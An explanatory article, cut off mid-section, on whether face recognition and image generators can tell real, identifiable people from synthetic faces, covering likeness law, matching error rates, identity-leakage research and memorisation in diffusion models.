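# Can image models reliably tell real, identifiable people from synthetic faces?

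## What does it mean to tell a real person from a synthetic face?

A likeness policy is a service's rule on when its users may depict or edit a real person. Many services that generate images or video forbid depicting real people without their consent but allow invented characters. A moderator who recognises a famous actor can apply such a rule quickly. Automating this is harder because most faces are not famous. The software needs a basis for deciding whether a face belongs to a real person and, if so, whether that person consented.

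People who ask whether a face is "real or synthetic" may be asking about origin (whether a camera recorded the image or a program generated it), about a match (whether the face looks enough like a living person to count as a picture of them), or about consent. A likeness policy depends on match and consent, but "synthetic", the usual word for a face that belongs to nobody, refers to origin. Strictly, a synthetic face is one that a generator made and that nobody intended as a picture of a real person, though it may still happen to look like someone.

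### How software makes and compares faces

An image generator learns from a very large collection of pictures, usually with captions. In a diffusion model, a common design, developers add random noise to the training pictures and train the model to remove it. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided at each step by the user's written request. It does not paste in a stored photograph. Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024), in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, note that models trained on pictures of many different people often produce blended, rather indistinct faces. Given enough pictures of one person, the same kind of model can show that person in settings where they were never photographed.

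Comparing faces requires different software. Face detection only locates a face in an image. A face recognition model then turns the face into a face embedding, a list of numbers computed so that embeddings of the same person are close together and those of different people are further apart. An operator sets a threshold for closeness, and the system treats any pair that passes it as the same person. Verification compares two images, as when a passport gate checks a traveller's face against their passport photo. Identification searches for a face in a gallery, a stored set of known faces.

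Either procedure can err in two directions. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly calls the same person. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between images of the same person that it wrongly rejects. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches but more false non-matches. Both rates apply to single comparisons, so false matches accumulate when a search compares a face against a large gallery. An empty search result shows only that nobody in the gallery matched, and no service has a gallery of everyone.

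### Four faces

| Image | Origin | Match with a living person | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a private person | Camera | Yes, but probably with nobody in the gallery | Unknown |
| Generated image of a named actor | Generator | Yes | Unknown |
| Invented face that resembles nobody known | Generator | None found | Nobody to ask |
| Invented face that happens to resemble a stranger | Generator | Yes, by chance | None, since nobody knew whom to ask |

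Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks the service to change the clothes. A search of a celebrity gallery finds no match, but a system that concluded the face was synthetic would be wrong. Evidence that the picture came from a camera is a better sign here that it shows a real person. It doesn't establish permission, since the user may be the person shown, may have asked them, or may have done neither. Such cases are not rare. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute and MIT, cites a study of "nudification" (the use of AI to remove or alter the clothing in a picture) on the forum 4chan. Non-celebrities made up 55.8% of the targets in that study, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. The figures come from different studies, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but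 a gallery of famous faces would miss many of the people at risk.

The generated image of an actor is the reverse case. A detector may correctly report that the image was made by AI, but that gives the service no reason to allow it. It is more useful to know how the likeness got into the image. Bariach and colleagues call a model "indexically sufficient" for a person when its own training lets it produce that person on request. If the model is not, the likeness may have come from a photograph the user uploaded or from an adapter, a small add-on file that teaches an existing generator a new subject. A prompt that names the actor is also strong evidence, but none of this evidence is in the finished picture. Whether the actor consented is also unknown, because they may have licensed the image. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, argues that a deepfake wrongs people when it overrides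 their authority over how their image is used, and that accounts focused mainly on harm are therefore incomplete. If that is right, an accurate "AI-generated" label does not fix the problem, because the actor's objection is to the use of their likeness and the label only identifies the image's origin.

Even experiments can confuse the origin of a face with whose face it matches. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 participants watched clips and judged whether the speaker was a named person. About 81% of their answers were scored as correct, and they accepted more than a quarter of the manipulated clips. The scoring treats each of these acceptances as a mistake about authenticity. But a good deepfake of an actor does show the actor's face, so a participant who thought the question was about whose face it was could reasonably accept the clip and be marked wrong.

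When an invented face resembles nobody known, a service may have decent reasons to let the image through: the prompt named nobody, the user uploaded no photograph, and no adapter was in use. These suggest that nobody set out to copy a person, but the face could still resemble a real person unknown to the service.

In *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, Shahreza and Marcel (2024) compared six collections of synthetic faces with the real photographs used to train their generators. For almost every synthetic face, they found a training photograph that a face recognition model classified as the same person, at a threshold that gives one false match in ten thousand comparisons on a standard benchmark. These matches looked like widespread copying of real people.

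Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, give good reason to doubt that reading. They took nine synthetic collections and five recognition models, and they also ran the comparison against real collections that a generator had never used. They set the false match rate at 0.1%, the minimum that Frontex, the EU's border agency, recommends for operational use. Against two large real collections, one of about 494,000 images and one of 4.2 million, at least 99.9% of the faces in every synthetic collection "matched" somebody, whether or not the generator had ever had access to those photographs. They call this phantom leakage. Real people show the same thing: a real photograph usually has a closer lookalike among photographs of other real people than among the synthetic faces. Most of these are chance matches, in which a synthetic face resembles a real person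 whom the generator did not copy. (Some copying does occur. One of the nine collections turned out to contain plain duplicates of real photographs.)

The 99.9% figure is based on pairs that a recognition model scores above a threshold, and it does not mean that a friend of the stranger would be fooled. It also depends heavily on the model. When one synthetic collection was tested against one set of celebrity photographs, the share of matches was 0.3% with one model and 97.4% with another. A service that checks whether a face matches anyone could therefore get nearly opposite results by changing supplier.

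### Why the pixels cannot always settle it

"Real person" describes a relation between an image and a population. If a generator happened to produce a file identical to a woman's passport photograph, any test that looks only at pixels would have to give both files the same result, even though only one came from photographing her. The files differ only in how they were made, which the file doesn't show. Whether either one matches somebody depends on who is alive, which is also not in the file. A similar problem arises with identical twins, because a photograph of one is a good match for the other, though only one of them may have agreed to it.

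Courts faced this problem long before image generators. Bariach and colleagues collect several disputes over lookalikes. In 2019 the singer Ariana Grande sued the clothing company Forever 21 over advertising with a model who, she said, looked "strikingly similar" to her and had similar clothes and hair. The pictures were real photographs and the model presumably agreed to pose, but neither fact would resolve the complaint, which was about the model's resemblance to Grande. In another case, a man sued the rapper Cardi B over an album cover that showed a model with his back tattoo but didn't show the model's face. The court left it to a jury to decide whether the figure was "sufficiently identifiable" as him.

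Bariach and colleagues conclude from such cases that a likeness depends more on a consensus of viewers than on any objective trait. They define it as a visual depiction that sufficiently identifies a person and is likely to leave viewers unsure whether it represents that person. This definition works well enough for Grande, whom millions of people can recognise. It is harder to apply to a private person, who may be recognisable only to family, classmates and colleagues who don't work for the service that has to decide.

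### What the law means by "identifiable"

The distinction matters most for intimate images. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means intimate images of an adult made or shared without that adult's consent. According to Mai and colleagues, the person must be real and identifiable. An explicit picture of an invented adult may break a service's rules on nudity, but it has no real, identifiable victim.

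The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to publish nonconsensual intimate images of an "identifiable individual". This means someone who appears in whole or in part in the image and whose "face, likeness, or other distinguishing characteristic" is displayed in connection with it. A unique birthmark can be enough. The Act has separate offences for authentic images and for "digital forgeries", which a reasonable person could not distinguish from an authentic depiction of that individual. Publishing either kind can be a crime, and the image's origin determines which offence applies. Consent to the creation of an intimate image does not establish consent to its publication.

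The law of England and Wales puts even less weight on origin. The sharing offence in UK Parliament's *Sexual Offences Act 2003* (2003) covers a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" another person in an intimate state. Since 6 February 2026, under UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), it has also been an offence to create a "purported intimate image" of an adult without consent, or to ask for one. The image must appear to be a photograph or film of the person. A request is an offence even if no image results, in which case there is no face to compare and the target has to be identified from the words of the request. The accused has not committed the offence if they reasonably believed that the other person consented, and the court must consider what steps the accused took to find out.

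A person can count as "identifiable" even if no one could recognise them from their face or anything else in the image. Under the US Senate's *DEFIANCE Act*, a bill on digital forgeries, information displayed with the picture can identify the person, presumably including a name in a caption. The UK's Law Commission, in recommendations that the blog post *Sexting* (2022) reproduces, advised against excluding images in which the victim "is not readily identifiable". A face-matching system given only the picture would miss such cases.

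Some offences concerning child sexual abuse material do not require a real child. Mai and colleagues explain that in England and Wales, one statute covers photorealistic "pseudo-photographs" of children and another covers non-realistic images, including cartoons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Child Pornography*, the US Supreme Court in 2002 struck down a ban on images that merely appeared to show a minor, to the extent that it covered pictures made without actual minors. Congress responded with narrower wording. *18 USC 1466A* now covers obscene depictions of minors of any kind, including drawings and cartoons. For a service, the fact that a character is invented may resolve a concern under a likeness policy, but it does not excuse a sexual image of a child.

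American law also separates being recognisable from being named. In the US Code's *Definitions for chapter 110*, which deals with the sexual exploitation of children, an "identifiable minor" is someone recognisable as an actual person, and prosecutors need not prove who the child is. According to the US Department of Justice's *Keeney Memorandum*, Congress added this rule to stop courts from demanding the child's specific identity, a risk the department had warned it about.

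Online services can judge content illegal with less certainty than a criminal court needs. The test in the *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026) from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, is whether there are "reasonable grounds to infer" an offence, and the guidance stresses context. It also lets services meet their takedown duties by enforcing their own broader rules. A service that bans all nudity can therefore remove nude images without judging whether they show an identifiable person, but a service that wants to allow nude images of invented adults and protect real ones has to make that judgement.

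### How similar is similar enough?

Mai and colleagues describe a scenario in which someone possesses an AI-generated intimate image in a place where possessing NCII is a crime, and nobody can tell whether its subject is fictional. If the subject is fictional, the image is not NCII, so identifiability determines whether there was an offence at all, as well as who the victim was. They find that existing guidance does not specify how similar an image must be to a person, which features count, or whether an automated tool has to reach the same decisions as a human investigator.

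The gap matters less for face swaps and inpainting than for fully generated faces. A face swap puts one person's face on another's body, and inpainting regenerates a chosen region of an existing picture. Both start from an image of a real person, so the output may contain that person's likeness, and if investigators can find the source image, it may show whose likeness it is. A fully generated face has no such source and may reproduce only some of a real person's features.

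Mai and colleagues point out that Shahreza and Marcel did not treat their numerical threshold as sufficient proof. When people reviewed the matched pairs, they found that some contained no visible face, and they disagreed about whether the faces in others were alike. Forensic examiners can also use skin marks, tattoos, and knuckle and vein patterns, but it is unclear whether these stay reliable in generated images, where a model may invent details such as moles. Mai and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment in which people's judgements of identity differed from computed similarity scores, though they caution that its altered faces were not made with modern deep-learning tools. Until lawmakers or regulators say whose judgement counts, a service that picks a threshold is also choosing its own definition of a real person.

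## Can face recognition show that a face belongs to nobody?

A face recognition system reports whether a face resembles someone in its gallery. It cannot report that a person does not exist, so to allow invented faces, a service has to infer that a face is invented when a search finds no match. The reliability of that inference depends partly on the software's error rates, but much more on who is in the gallery.

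### From a picture to a score

A detector first finds each face in the picture and marks a few landmarks on it, such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth. The software then rotates, shifts and scales the picture until the landmarks are in standard positions. *FaceKit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for studying rare genetic diseases from photographs, uses five landmarks and cuts out a square of 112 by 112 pixels. A neural network turns the square into a face embedding, often a list of 512 numbers.

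To compare two embeddings, a and b, most systems compute their cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors removes the effect of their overall size, so the score depends only on direction. Two embeddings that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. If the score passes the threshold, the system reports a match. *HyperFace* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2024) treats embeddings as points on the surface of a sphere in 512 dimensions.

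Match thresholds can be low. In *On the Biometric Capacity of Generative Face Models*, Boddeti, Sreekumar and Ross (2023) used a version of ArcFace, a common recognition model, for which a similarity of 0.2125, or an angle of about 78 degrees between embeddings, gave a false match rate of 0.1% on a standard collection of photographs. If embeddings pointed in random directions, fewer than one pair in a million would be that close, but about one in a thousand pairs of photographs of different people is, because human faces are alike and their embeddings cluster in part of the sphere. Each model needs its own threshold. For the same false match rate, Borsukiewicz and colleagues used 0.2316 with EdgeFace.

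ArcFace gets its name and its accuracy from a training method that adds a margin to an angle. During training, the network sees many photographs of known people and keeps a reference direction for each person. For a photograph of person y, let θ_y be the angle between its embedding and that person's direction, and θ_j the angle to the direction of some other person j. Training adjusts the network to reduce this quantity:

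loss = −log [ e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ e^(s·cos θ_j) ) ]

The sum runs over everyone except y, and s is a constant that sharpens the contrast between angles. Without the margin m, training would do little to improve the network once a photograph was somewhat closer to the right person than to anyone else. With a margin of 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), a photograph that lies 40 degrees from its own person's direction is treated as if it were 69 degrees away. To lower the loss, the network has to group each person's photographs more tightly and move different people further apart. The older SphereFace model multiplies the angle instead of adding to it (Tinsley, Czajka and Flynn, 2021, *This Face Does Not Exist... But It Might Be Yours!*).

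This loss doesn't depend on whether a person exists, and an invented face gets an embedding like any other. Embeddings can still carry traces of an image's origin. Chen and colleagues found that the synthetic and real faces in their study were largely separable in embedding space. This might help detect generated images, but a generated image can still resemble a real person.

### What the NIST tests measure

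The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known public tests of face recognition. For identification, NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) uses two error rates. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for an enrolled person that fail to return that person. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for someone who is not enrolled that return a candidate. Both rates depend on the threshold and the number of people in the gallery. With the threshold at zero, which NIST calls "investigation" mode, the system always lists the closest candidates, however poor the matches, and a human examiner decides.

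The best algorithms rarely miss an enrolled person. In February 2023, one from the French company Idemia matched 99.88% of faces in a test with 12 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15% for an NEC algorithm. In August, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its algorithm ranked first in all the mugshot tests, including one with a gallery of 12 million people, and made more than 40% fewer errors on visa and border photographs than its 2025 entry. The announcement gives no absolute error rates.

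NIST also tests verification, with a default false match rate of one in a million. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* describes an algorithm that ranked slightly above the middle of more than 350. At that false match rate, in its best category, the algorithm wrongly rejected 1.08% of pairs of border photographs showing the same person.

Mugshots and visa pictures are easier to match than the pictures people upload to an image generator. NIST (2021) corrected its results by removing profile views, faces in tattoos and on T-shirts, and photographs hanging on the wall behind the subject, none of which should have been in the test. Miss rates then fell for every algorithm. Matchers cannot process some pictures at all, so they never compare them. When Tinsley and colleagues ran 70,000 photographs from the website Flickr through five face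 matchers, at least one matcher failed to process 12,906 of them. Only 628 of 70,000 synthetic faces failed in the same way, perhaps because the generator was trained on pictures with easily detectable faces. A service that treated "no usable face" as "no match" would therefore make that mistake more often with real people than with synthetic faces.

Error rates also differ between demographic groups. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*, a summary of the NIST findings, reports that false positive rates are often more than 100 times higher for the group with the lowest accuracy than for the group with the highest. Results are also worse for children and elderly people than for middle-aged adults. But the absolute differences are often below one percentage point, and many algorithms correctly accept 98 to 99% of genuine pairs in every group.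 A hundredfold difference in false matches matters much more when searching a large gallery than when unlocking a phone.

Close relatives also limit what face recognition can show. In slides on the 12-million mugshot gallery, Patrick Grother of NIST finds that some pairs recorded as different people score as high as genuine matches. He attributes these to twins, siblings and labelling errors in which one person appears under two identities. By his figures, about 0.7% of people in the United States are identical twins and another 2.4% are fraternal twins. Twins are enough of a problem that NIST evaluated them separately in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, by Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022).

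### How often a stranger matches by chance

Suppose a generator produces a face that copies nobody, and a service compares it with a gallery of N people. Let f be the false match rate. One comparison avoids a false match with probability 1 − f. If the comparisons are independent, all N of them avoid it with probability (1 − f)^N, so the probability of at least one false match is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^N

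The expected number of false matches is N × f. At NIST's default rate of one in a million, the results are as follows.

| Gallery | People (N) | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public figures | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| A large city | 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| The NIST mugshot gallery | 12 million | 12 | More than 99.99% |
| Everyone alive | 8 billion | 8,000 | Practically certain |

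A gallery of public figures is therefore workable. About one invented face in a hundred would set off a false alarm, and the service could send those cases to a second check. With a gallery of everyone alive, each invented face would match about 8,000 people, so the service would learn almost nothing from a match.

A stricter threshold reduces the number of false matches. To keep the chance of a false match at 1% in a gallery of 8 billion, f would have to be about one in 800 billion. Twelve million people form about 72 trillion pairs, which is enough to look for an error that rare. But Grother attributes the highest-scoring pairs to twins, siblings and bad labels, so it would be hard to tell the software's mistakes from mistakes in the records. Such a threshold would also fail to match more genuine photographs of the people it was meant to protect.

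The formula assumes that every comparison is an independent draw with the same f, but some faces are ordinary and have many lookalikes, while others have few. For a gallery of a million people and an average f of one in a million, the formula predicts that 63% of invented faces would produce a match. If one invented face in ten had a false match rate of one in 100,000 and the rest never matched anyone, only about 10% would. There would still be an average of one match per face, because the ordinary faces would match about ten people each. Calculating the expected number of matches therefore requires only the right average f, but calculating the probability of at least one match also requires independence.

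Demographic differences can push the result the other way. If f is one in a million for the group with the fewest false matches, it is one in 10,000 for a group with a rate 100 times as high. When a face is compared with 10,000 people from its own group, the chance of a false match is 1% for the first group and 63% for the second. A service with a single threshold could therefore approve nearly all invented faces from one group and refuse most from another.

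### What an empty search shows

A search can return no match because the person is not enrolled, because the system missed an enrolled person, or because it could not process the face. The NIST results are mainly about missed matches, but for a service with a gallery of famous people, it matters far more that the person may not be enrolled.

Suppose that half the faces a service checks belong to real people, half are invented, and its gallery contains every celebrity. Suppose also that 55.8% of the real people are not celebrities, the share in the study of "nudification" targets on 4chan mentioned earlier. With a miss rate of 0.15%, the search finds no match for about 56% of the real people. If one in a hundred invented faces produces a chance match, the search finds no match for the other 99%. About 36% of the faces without a match therefore belong to real people, compared with 50% of all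 the faces checked.

Cutting the miss rate by 40%, an improvement like the one IDEMIA Public Security announced, would leave that 36% unchanged to the nearest percentage point. Enrolling more private people would help more, but each addition would also increase the number of chance matches and reduce privacy.

### Do synthetic faces copy the people in the training data?

Researchers have mostly studied the narrower question of identity leakage, which is whether generated faces reproduce identities from the data used to train or steer the generator. *Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025) lists avoiding such leakage first among seven requirements for synthetic face collections, meaning that similarity scores should not clearly point to specific real people in the training data. A face could meet this requirement and still look exactly like someone whose photograph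 was never used to train or steer the generator.

Tinsley and colleagues tested StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to make faces while a second learns to tell them from photographs. StyleGAN2 had been trained on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 Flickr portraits. The researchers generated 70,000 faces and used five face matchers to compare them with the real portraits. As measured by ArcFace and SphereFace, the real portraits were closer to the generated faces than to one another. FaceNet and an open-source package called face_recognition showed a slight difference in the opposite direction, and the commercial MegaMatcher showed no significant difference. The quality of the matchers did not explain the pattern, since ArcFace ranked second and SphereFace fourth of the five in a separate test of how well they distinguished different people.

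Pairs of a real and a generated face matched 6.6 times as often as pairs of real portraits, at an ArcFace threshold that produced one false match per thousand real pairs. Tinsley and colleagues take this to mean that people in the training data are at greater risk than people outside it. But the real portraits in both comparisons came from the training data, so the experiment didn't test whether outsiders would match less often. The generated faces may have been close to everyone. The researchers used a setting that keeps generated faces nearer to the average of what the generator has learned, and average faces probably have more lookalikes.

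*This Person (Probably) Exists. Identity Membership Attacks Against GAN Generated Faces* (2021) describes an attack on these networks that picks out individual generated faces with the same identity as a training photograph, even when the picture is new. According to its abstract, which Schneier (2021) reproduces in *Recovering Real Faces from Face-Generation ML System*, a person who is over-represented in the training data can be exposed even if the data are otherwise diverse. Celebrities are over-represented in most large image collections. In *SynthProv*, Singh, Bhatia and colleagues (2024) studied leakage from StyleGAN2 by linking each synthetic face to the real people it follows most closely, which requires access to the generator.

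In *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, almost every synthetic face had a match in the training photographs, but that alone is weak evidence of copying. Three of the six collections used generators trained on FFHQ, which contains 70,000 portraits. At a false match rate of one in ten thousand, a synthetic face copied from nobody would have seven chance matches in FFHQ on average, and a 99.9% chance of at least one.

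The study's visual comparisons are better evidence. Shahreza and Marcel examined the 1,500 highest-scoring pairs for each collection and presented as leaked only those on which several observers all agreed. They excluded pictures of children, because recognition models make many errors with them and people also struggle to tell whether two pictures show the same child. Convincing cases remained in all six collections, including DCFace. Its developers had already removed synthetic faces that scored above a set similarity to the training photographs, but this filter evidently missed some copies.

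### Why the formula and the experiments disagree

Borsukiewicz and colleagues made the missing comparison with outsiders. They calibrated each model's 0.1% threshold on pairs of different people from a standard benchmark, then counted the synthetic images whose closest real photograph passed that threshold. The results for HyperFace, a collection of 640,000 synthetic images, show the phantom leakage described earlier and the disagreement between models. The ensemble in the last column averages the scores of all five recognition models.

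| Real collection | People | Used to train HyperFace's generator? | Formula | IResNet18 | TransFace | EdgeFace | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 10,177 | Yes | Over 99.9% | 0.3% | 57.4% | 97.4% | 8.8% |
| FFHQ | Up to 70,000 | Yes | Over 99.9% | 7.5% | 88.1% | 99.4% | 42.4% |
| CASIA-WebFace | 10,572 | No | Over 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| WebFace4M | 205,990 | Yes | Over 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

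The formula column assumes f = 0.1% and counts each person once. Its predictions fit CASIA-WebFace and WebFace4M perfectly, and counting every photograph would only push them closer to 100%. Phantom leakage is therefore roughly what to expect when a threshold meant for a single comparison is applied to the best match among many thousands.

IResNet18 found CelebA matches for only 0.3% of the synthetic faces, which is puzzling because CelebA contains nearly as many people as CASIA-WebFace and the generator was trained on it. By the formula, that result implies a false match rate of about three in ten million, more than 3,000 times lower than the nominal 0.1%. EdgeFace found matches for 97.4%, which implies a false match rate of about 0.036%, much closer to the nominal rate.

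The likely reason is that f depends on the pictures as well as the recognition model. The researchers calibrated their thresholds on pairs of real photographs from one benchmark, then applied them to synthetic-real pairs from other collections. They found that all nine synthetic collections aligned poorly with CelebA and described a domain gap, a mismatch in structure between the synthetic and real images. Such a gap could come from differences in cropping or image processing as well as from the faces themselves. It also breaks the independence assumption, because if something about a synthetic image places its embedding far from all the CelebA photographs, its 10,177 comparisons all fail to match for the same reason.

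The false match rate on a supplier's data sheet may therefore be wrong by a factor of thousands, in either direction, when a service uses the system to check generated images. The service would have to measure the rate again on its own images and gallery.

### Scaled Overlap

As an alternative to thresholds, Borsukiewicz and colleagues propose a measure called Scaled Overlap. For every synthetic image, they take its similarity to the closest real image. For every real image, they take its similarity to the closest image of a different real person. They average each score over the five recognition models and then compute

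SO(S, R) = 100 × ∫ f_S(x) · F_R(x) dx, for x from −1 to 1

Here S is the synthetic collection and R the real one, f_S is the distribution of the synthetic scores, and F_R(x) is the share of real scores at or below x. Scaled Overlap is the probability, in percent, that a randomly chosen synthetic score is higher than a randomly chosen real one. Suppose the synthetic scores are 0.3 and 0.5 and the real scores are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The synthetic score is higher in three of the six pairings, so Scaled Overlap is 50. At 50, synthetic faces are as close to real people as real people are to one another. Higher values are a sign of leakage.

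HyperFace's match rate against CASIA-WebFace is 100%, but its Scaled Overlap is only 5.3, because real people in that collection nearly always have closer lookalikes among themselves. Against CelebA, where EdgeFace had found matches for 97.4%, the Scaled Overlap is 0.2.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues also average the embeddings of all images of each person, real or synthetic, and compare the averages. Three collections scored above 50 on this comparison: IDNet (57.1) and SFace2 (68.5), both against CASIA-WebFace, and CemiFace (93.3) against WebFace4M. IDNet and SFace2 had scored below 30 on single images. In these two collections, the average of many pictures of a synthetic person came suspiciously close to a real person, even though a single picture was usually no closer to a real photograph than one would expect.

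As mentioned earlier, five of the 55 images of each synthetic person in CemiFace were copies of real photographs. After the researchers removed these copies, the score for identities fell only to 89. CemiFace's generator was trained on CASIA-WebFace, but the strongest leakage came from WebFace4M, which was used to train the recognition model whose output determined which face the generator drew, so checking only the generator's training data would have missed most of the leakage.

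Most synthetic faces resemble several people. The ten real photographs closest to a synthetic image typically showed six to eight different people. In most collections, one person dominated those ten photographs for fewer than 5% of synthetic images. This fits the idea that generators mainly blend faces.

Scaled Overlap cannot show that the face in an individual picture belongs to nobody, and it was proposed as a measure for whole collections. It is also insensitive to rare copying. The score has been shown to rise in proportion to the share of leaked images, so if one image in a hundred showed a copied person, the score could rise by at most one point. It also requires the training photographs, which the developers of large commercial image models often do not disclose.

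### An audit that found no excess

FaceKit includes a generator that makes faces typical of 50 rare genetic diseases. Many of its training photographs show children, and patients with the same syndrome often look alike, so leakage and chance matches were both serious possibilities. To test for leakage, Chen and colleagues trained a second generator of the same design on 3,602 photographs of 2,547 patients and kept back 957 photographs of 661 other patients. They then generated 4,785 faces, 4,746 of them usable.

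For each photograph of the patients they had held out of training, they found the closest training photograph from the same disease group, then set the threshold so that 1% of the held-out photographs would count as matches. This is a rate per search, so it already accounts for the size of the gallery and the resemblance between patients with the same syndrome, whereas the 0.1% in the Borsukiewicz study is a rate per comparison. At this setting, ArcFace flagged 0.17% of the synthetic faces, and two other recognition models flagged 0.13% and 0.15%. The synthetic faces also matched less often than the real patients at looser thresholds. When 20% of the held-out photographs counted as matches, the three models flagged between 12.7% and 16.0% of the synthetic faces.

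This is good evidence against widespread copying, and the held-out patients make it a fairer test than a fixed threshold. But if a generator imitated the patients perfectly without copying any of them, about 1% of its faces should have been flagged. The much lower figure probably reflects the separation between synthetic and real embeddings noted above, which could make the test miss a few copies. The six to eight faces flagged for each model might also include a recognisable patient. A more sensitive comparison showed a slight shift towards the training patients, but it was statistically distinguishable from zero with only one of the three models. Chen and colleagues add that they could not directly audit the generator they released, because it was trained on all the photographs and no unseen patients remained for comparison.

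The audit is compatible with the leakage that Borsukiewicz and colleagues found in three collections, because generators differ and each result applies only to the generator tested. Chen and colleagues also did not look for resemblances to people outside their patient database.

### How many different people can a generator draw?

If a generator could produce an unlimited variety of faces, a service might hope to find some that were far from every real person. Boddeti and colleagues estimated the number of distinct identities a generator can produce, which they call its biometric capacity. They treat this as a packing problem, asking how many patches, each covering the images of one person, fit into the region of the embedding sphere that the generator's faces cover.

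capacity = A(θ + δ) / A(φ + δ)

A is the area of a cap on the sphere. The angle θ describes the spread of all the generator's faces, φ the spread of one person's images, and δ the tolerance at the chosen false match rate. For StyleGAN3, a successor to StyleGAN2, the estimated capacity was at most 1.43 million identities at a false match rate of 0.1%. A looser threshold makes each patch larger, so the number falls to 17,960 at 1% and to 562 at 10%. For DCFace, the figure at 0.1% was 11,900.

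The gap between the two generators is partly due to the method. DCFace can make many images of one invented person, so Boddeti and colleagues could measure φ directly. StyleGAN3 cannot do this on request, so they had to use a value from real photographs. The StyleGAN3 estimate changed when they took that value from a different collection. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) still lists the theoretical limits of generating new identities as a topic for future research.

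Even as a rough upper limit, 1.43 million is far smaller than the world's population of 8 billion. If real faces occupied about the same region as StyleGAN3's, each patch would contain about 5,600 living people on average. The actual crowding would be worse, because capacity is the number of faces that fit when packed as efficiently as possible, and real faces cluster.

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel made the invented people in HyperFace distinct from one another by moving 10,000 points on the embedding sphere until the closest two were as far apart as possible. They also had to keep the points near the embeddings of existing face images, because much of the sphere corresponds to no face. This method doesn't ensure that the invented people differ from real people. A developer could add a rule that pushed the points away from a gallery of real faces, but it would protect only the people in that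 gallery.

### When people look at the matches

Many of the resemblances that software reports are hard for a person to see. Boddeti and colleagues looked at the most similar pairs among 50,000 faces from each of two generators and found that even these did not appear to show the same person. Tinsley and colleagues used each matcher to find the three synthetic faces closest to a given portrait, and the faces MegaMatcher returned differed from the portrait in age, sex and race. These were the closest faces available, but they scored only around 9, far below the 72 that MegaMatcher requires for a match at a false match rate of one in a million.

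A proper comparison of human and machine judgement would need pairs with known answers as well as pairs that include a synthetic face. *A Study of the Human Perception of Synthetic Faces* (2021) used both kinds, pairing real faces with another photograph of the same person, a photograph of somebody else, or a synthetic face made partly from the original. One of its two methods blended each real face with seven to ten donors, so the synthetic face kept some of the original person's features. With pairs like these, researchers can test how much of a face must remain before viewers judge it to be the same person, and whether a recognition model has the same threshold.

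Human review also depends on finding the right picture to compare. The observers in *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* could judge whether two pictures looked alike only after software had found the second one. If they had seen only the synthetic face, they could not have known that it resembled a real person they had never seen.

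## How do image models learn the faces of particular people?

A face search depends on its gallery, but many image generators have already learned some faces from their training data. Training teaches a generator to produce faces from names, so it may be able to draw an actor on request. To use it to recognise real people in pictures, a service would need the generator to connect a face it is given with a name.

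### From captions to faces

As described earlier, a diffusion model learns by removing noise from captioned pictures. For a picture x with added noise ε, the network f receives the noisy picture, the noise level t and the caption c, which a text encoder has turned into numbers. The network estimates the noise, and training reduces the squared error:

loss = ‖ε − f(√a · x + √(1 − a) · ε, t, c)‖²

The number a falls towards 0 as the noise level rises, so less of the picture survives. When little is left, the noisy image no longer shows whose face it is, so the network makes smaller errors if it uses the name in the caption. Across hundreds of photographs of one actor, the clothes and backgrounds change but the face stays much the same, so the network learns to associate the name mainly with the face.

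Captions are an imperfect guide to who is in a picture. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, found that people appeared in only about 60% of the training images whose captions mentioned them. Group photographs also make it harder to tell which face belongs to a name. The training data contained 706 images of Cacee Cobb, but she was alone in only six, and the model produced poor likenesses of her.

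When a user asks for a picture, most generators make two estimates at each step, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerate the difference:

guided estimate = estimate without prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

The weight w is usually greater than 1. According to *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025), the estimate without a prompt starts close to an average of the training data, so this step amplifies the differences between a memorised picture and that average.

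### Copying a photograph and learning a face

A model may reproduce a particular training photograph, or it may learn a face well enough to show it in new scenes. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) measured copying in Stable Diffusion, a popular model that anyone can download. The researchers took the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in its training data and generated 500 images from each picture's caption. Different random noise normally produces different pictures, so they flagged a caption when at least ten of its 500 images were nearly identical. They then compared the flagged images with the training data and found 94 copies by a strict pixel measure. Inspection by eye raised the total to 109. In 58% of the copies, the main subject was a recognisable person.

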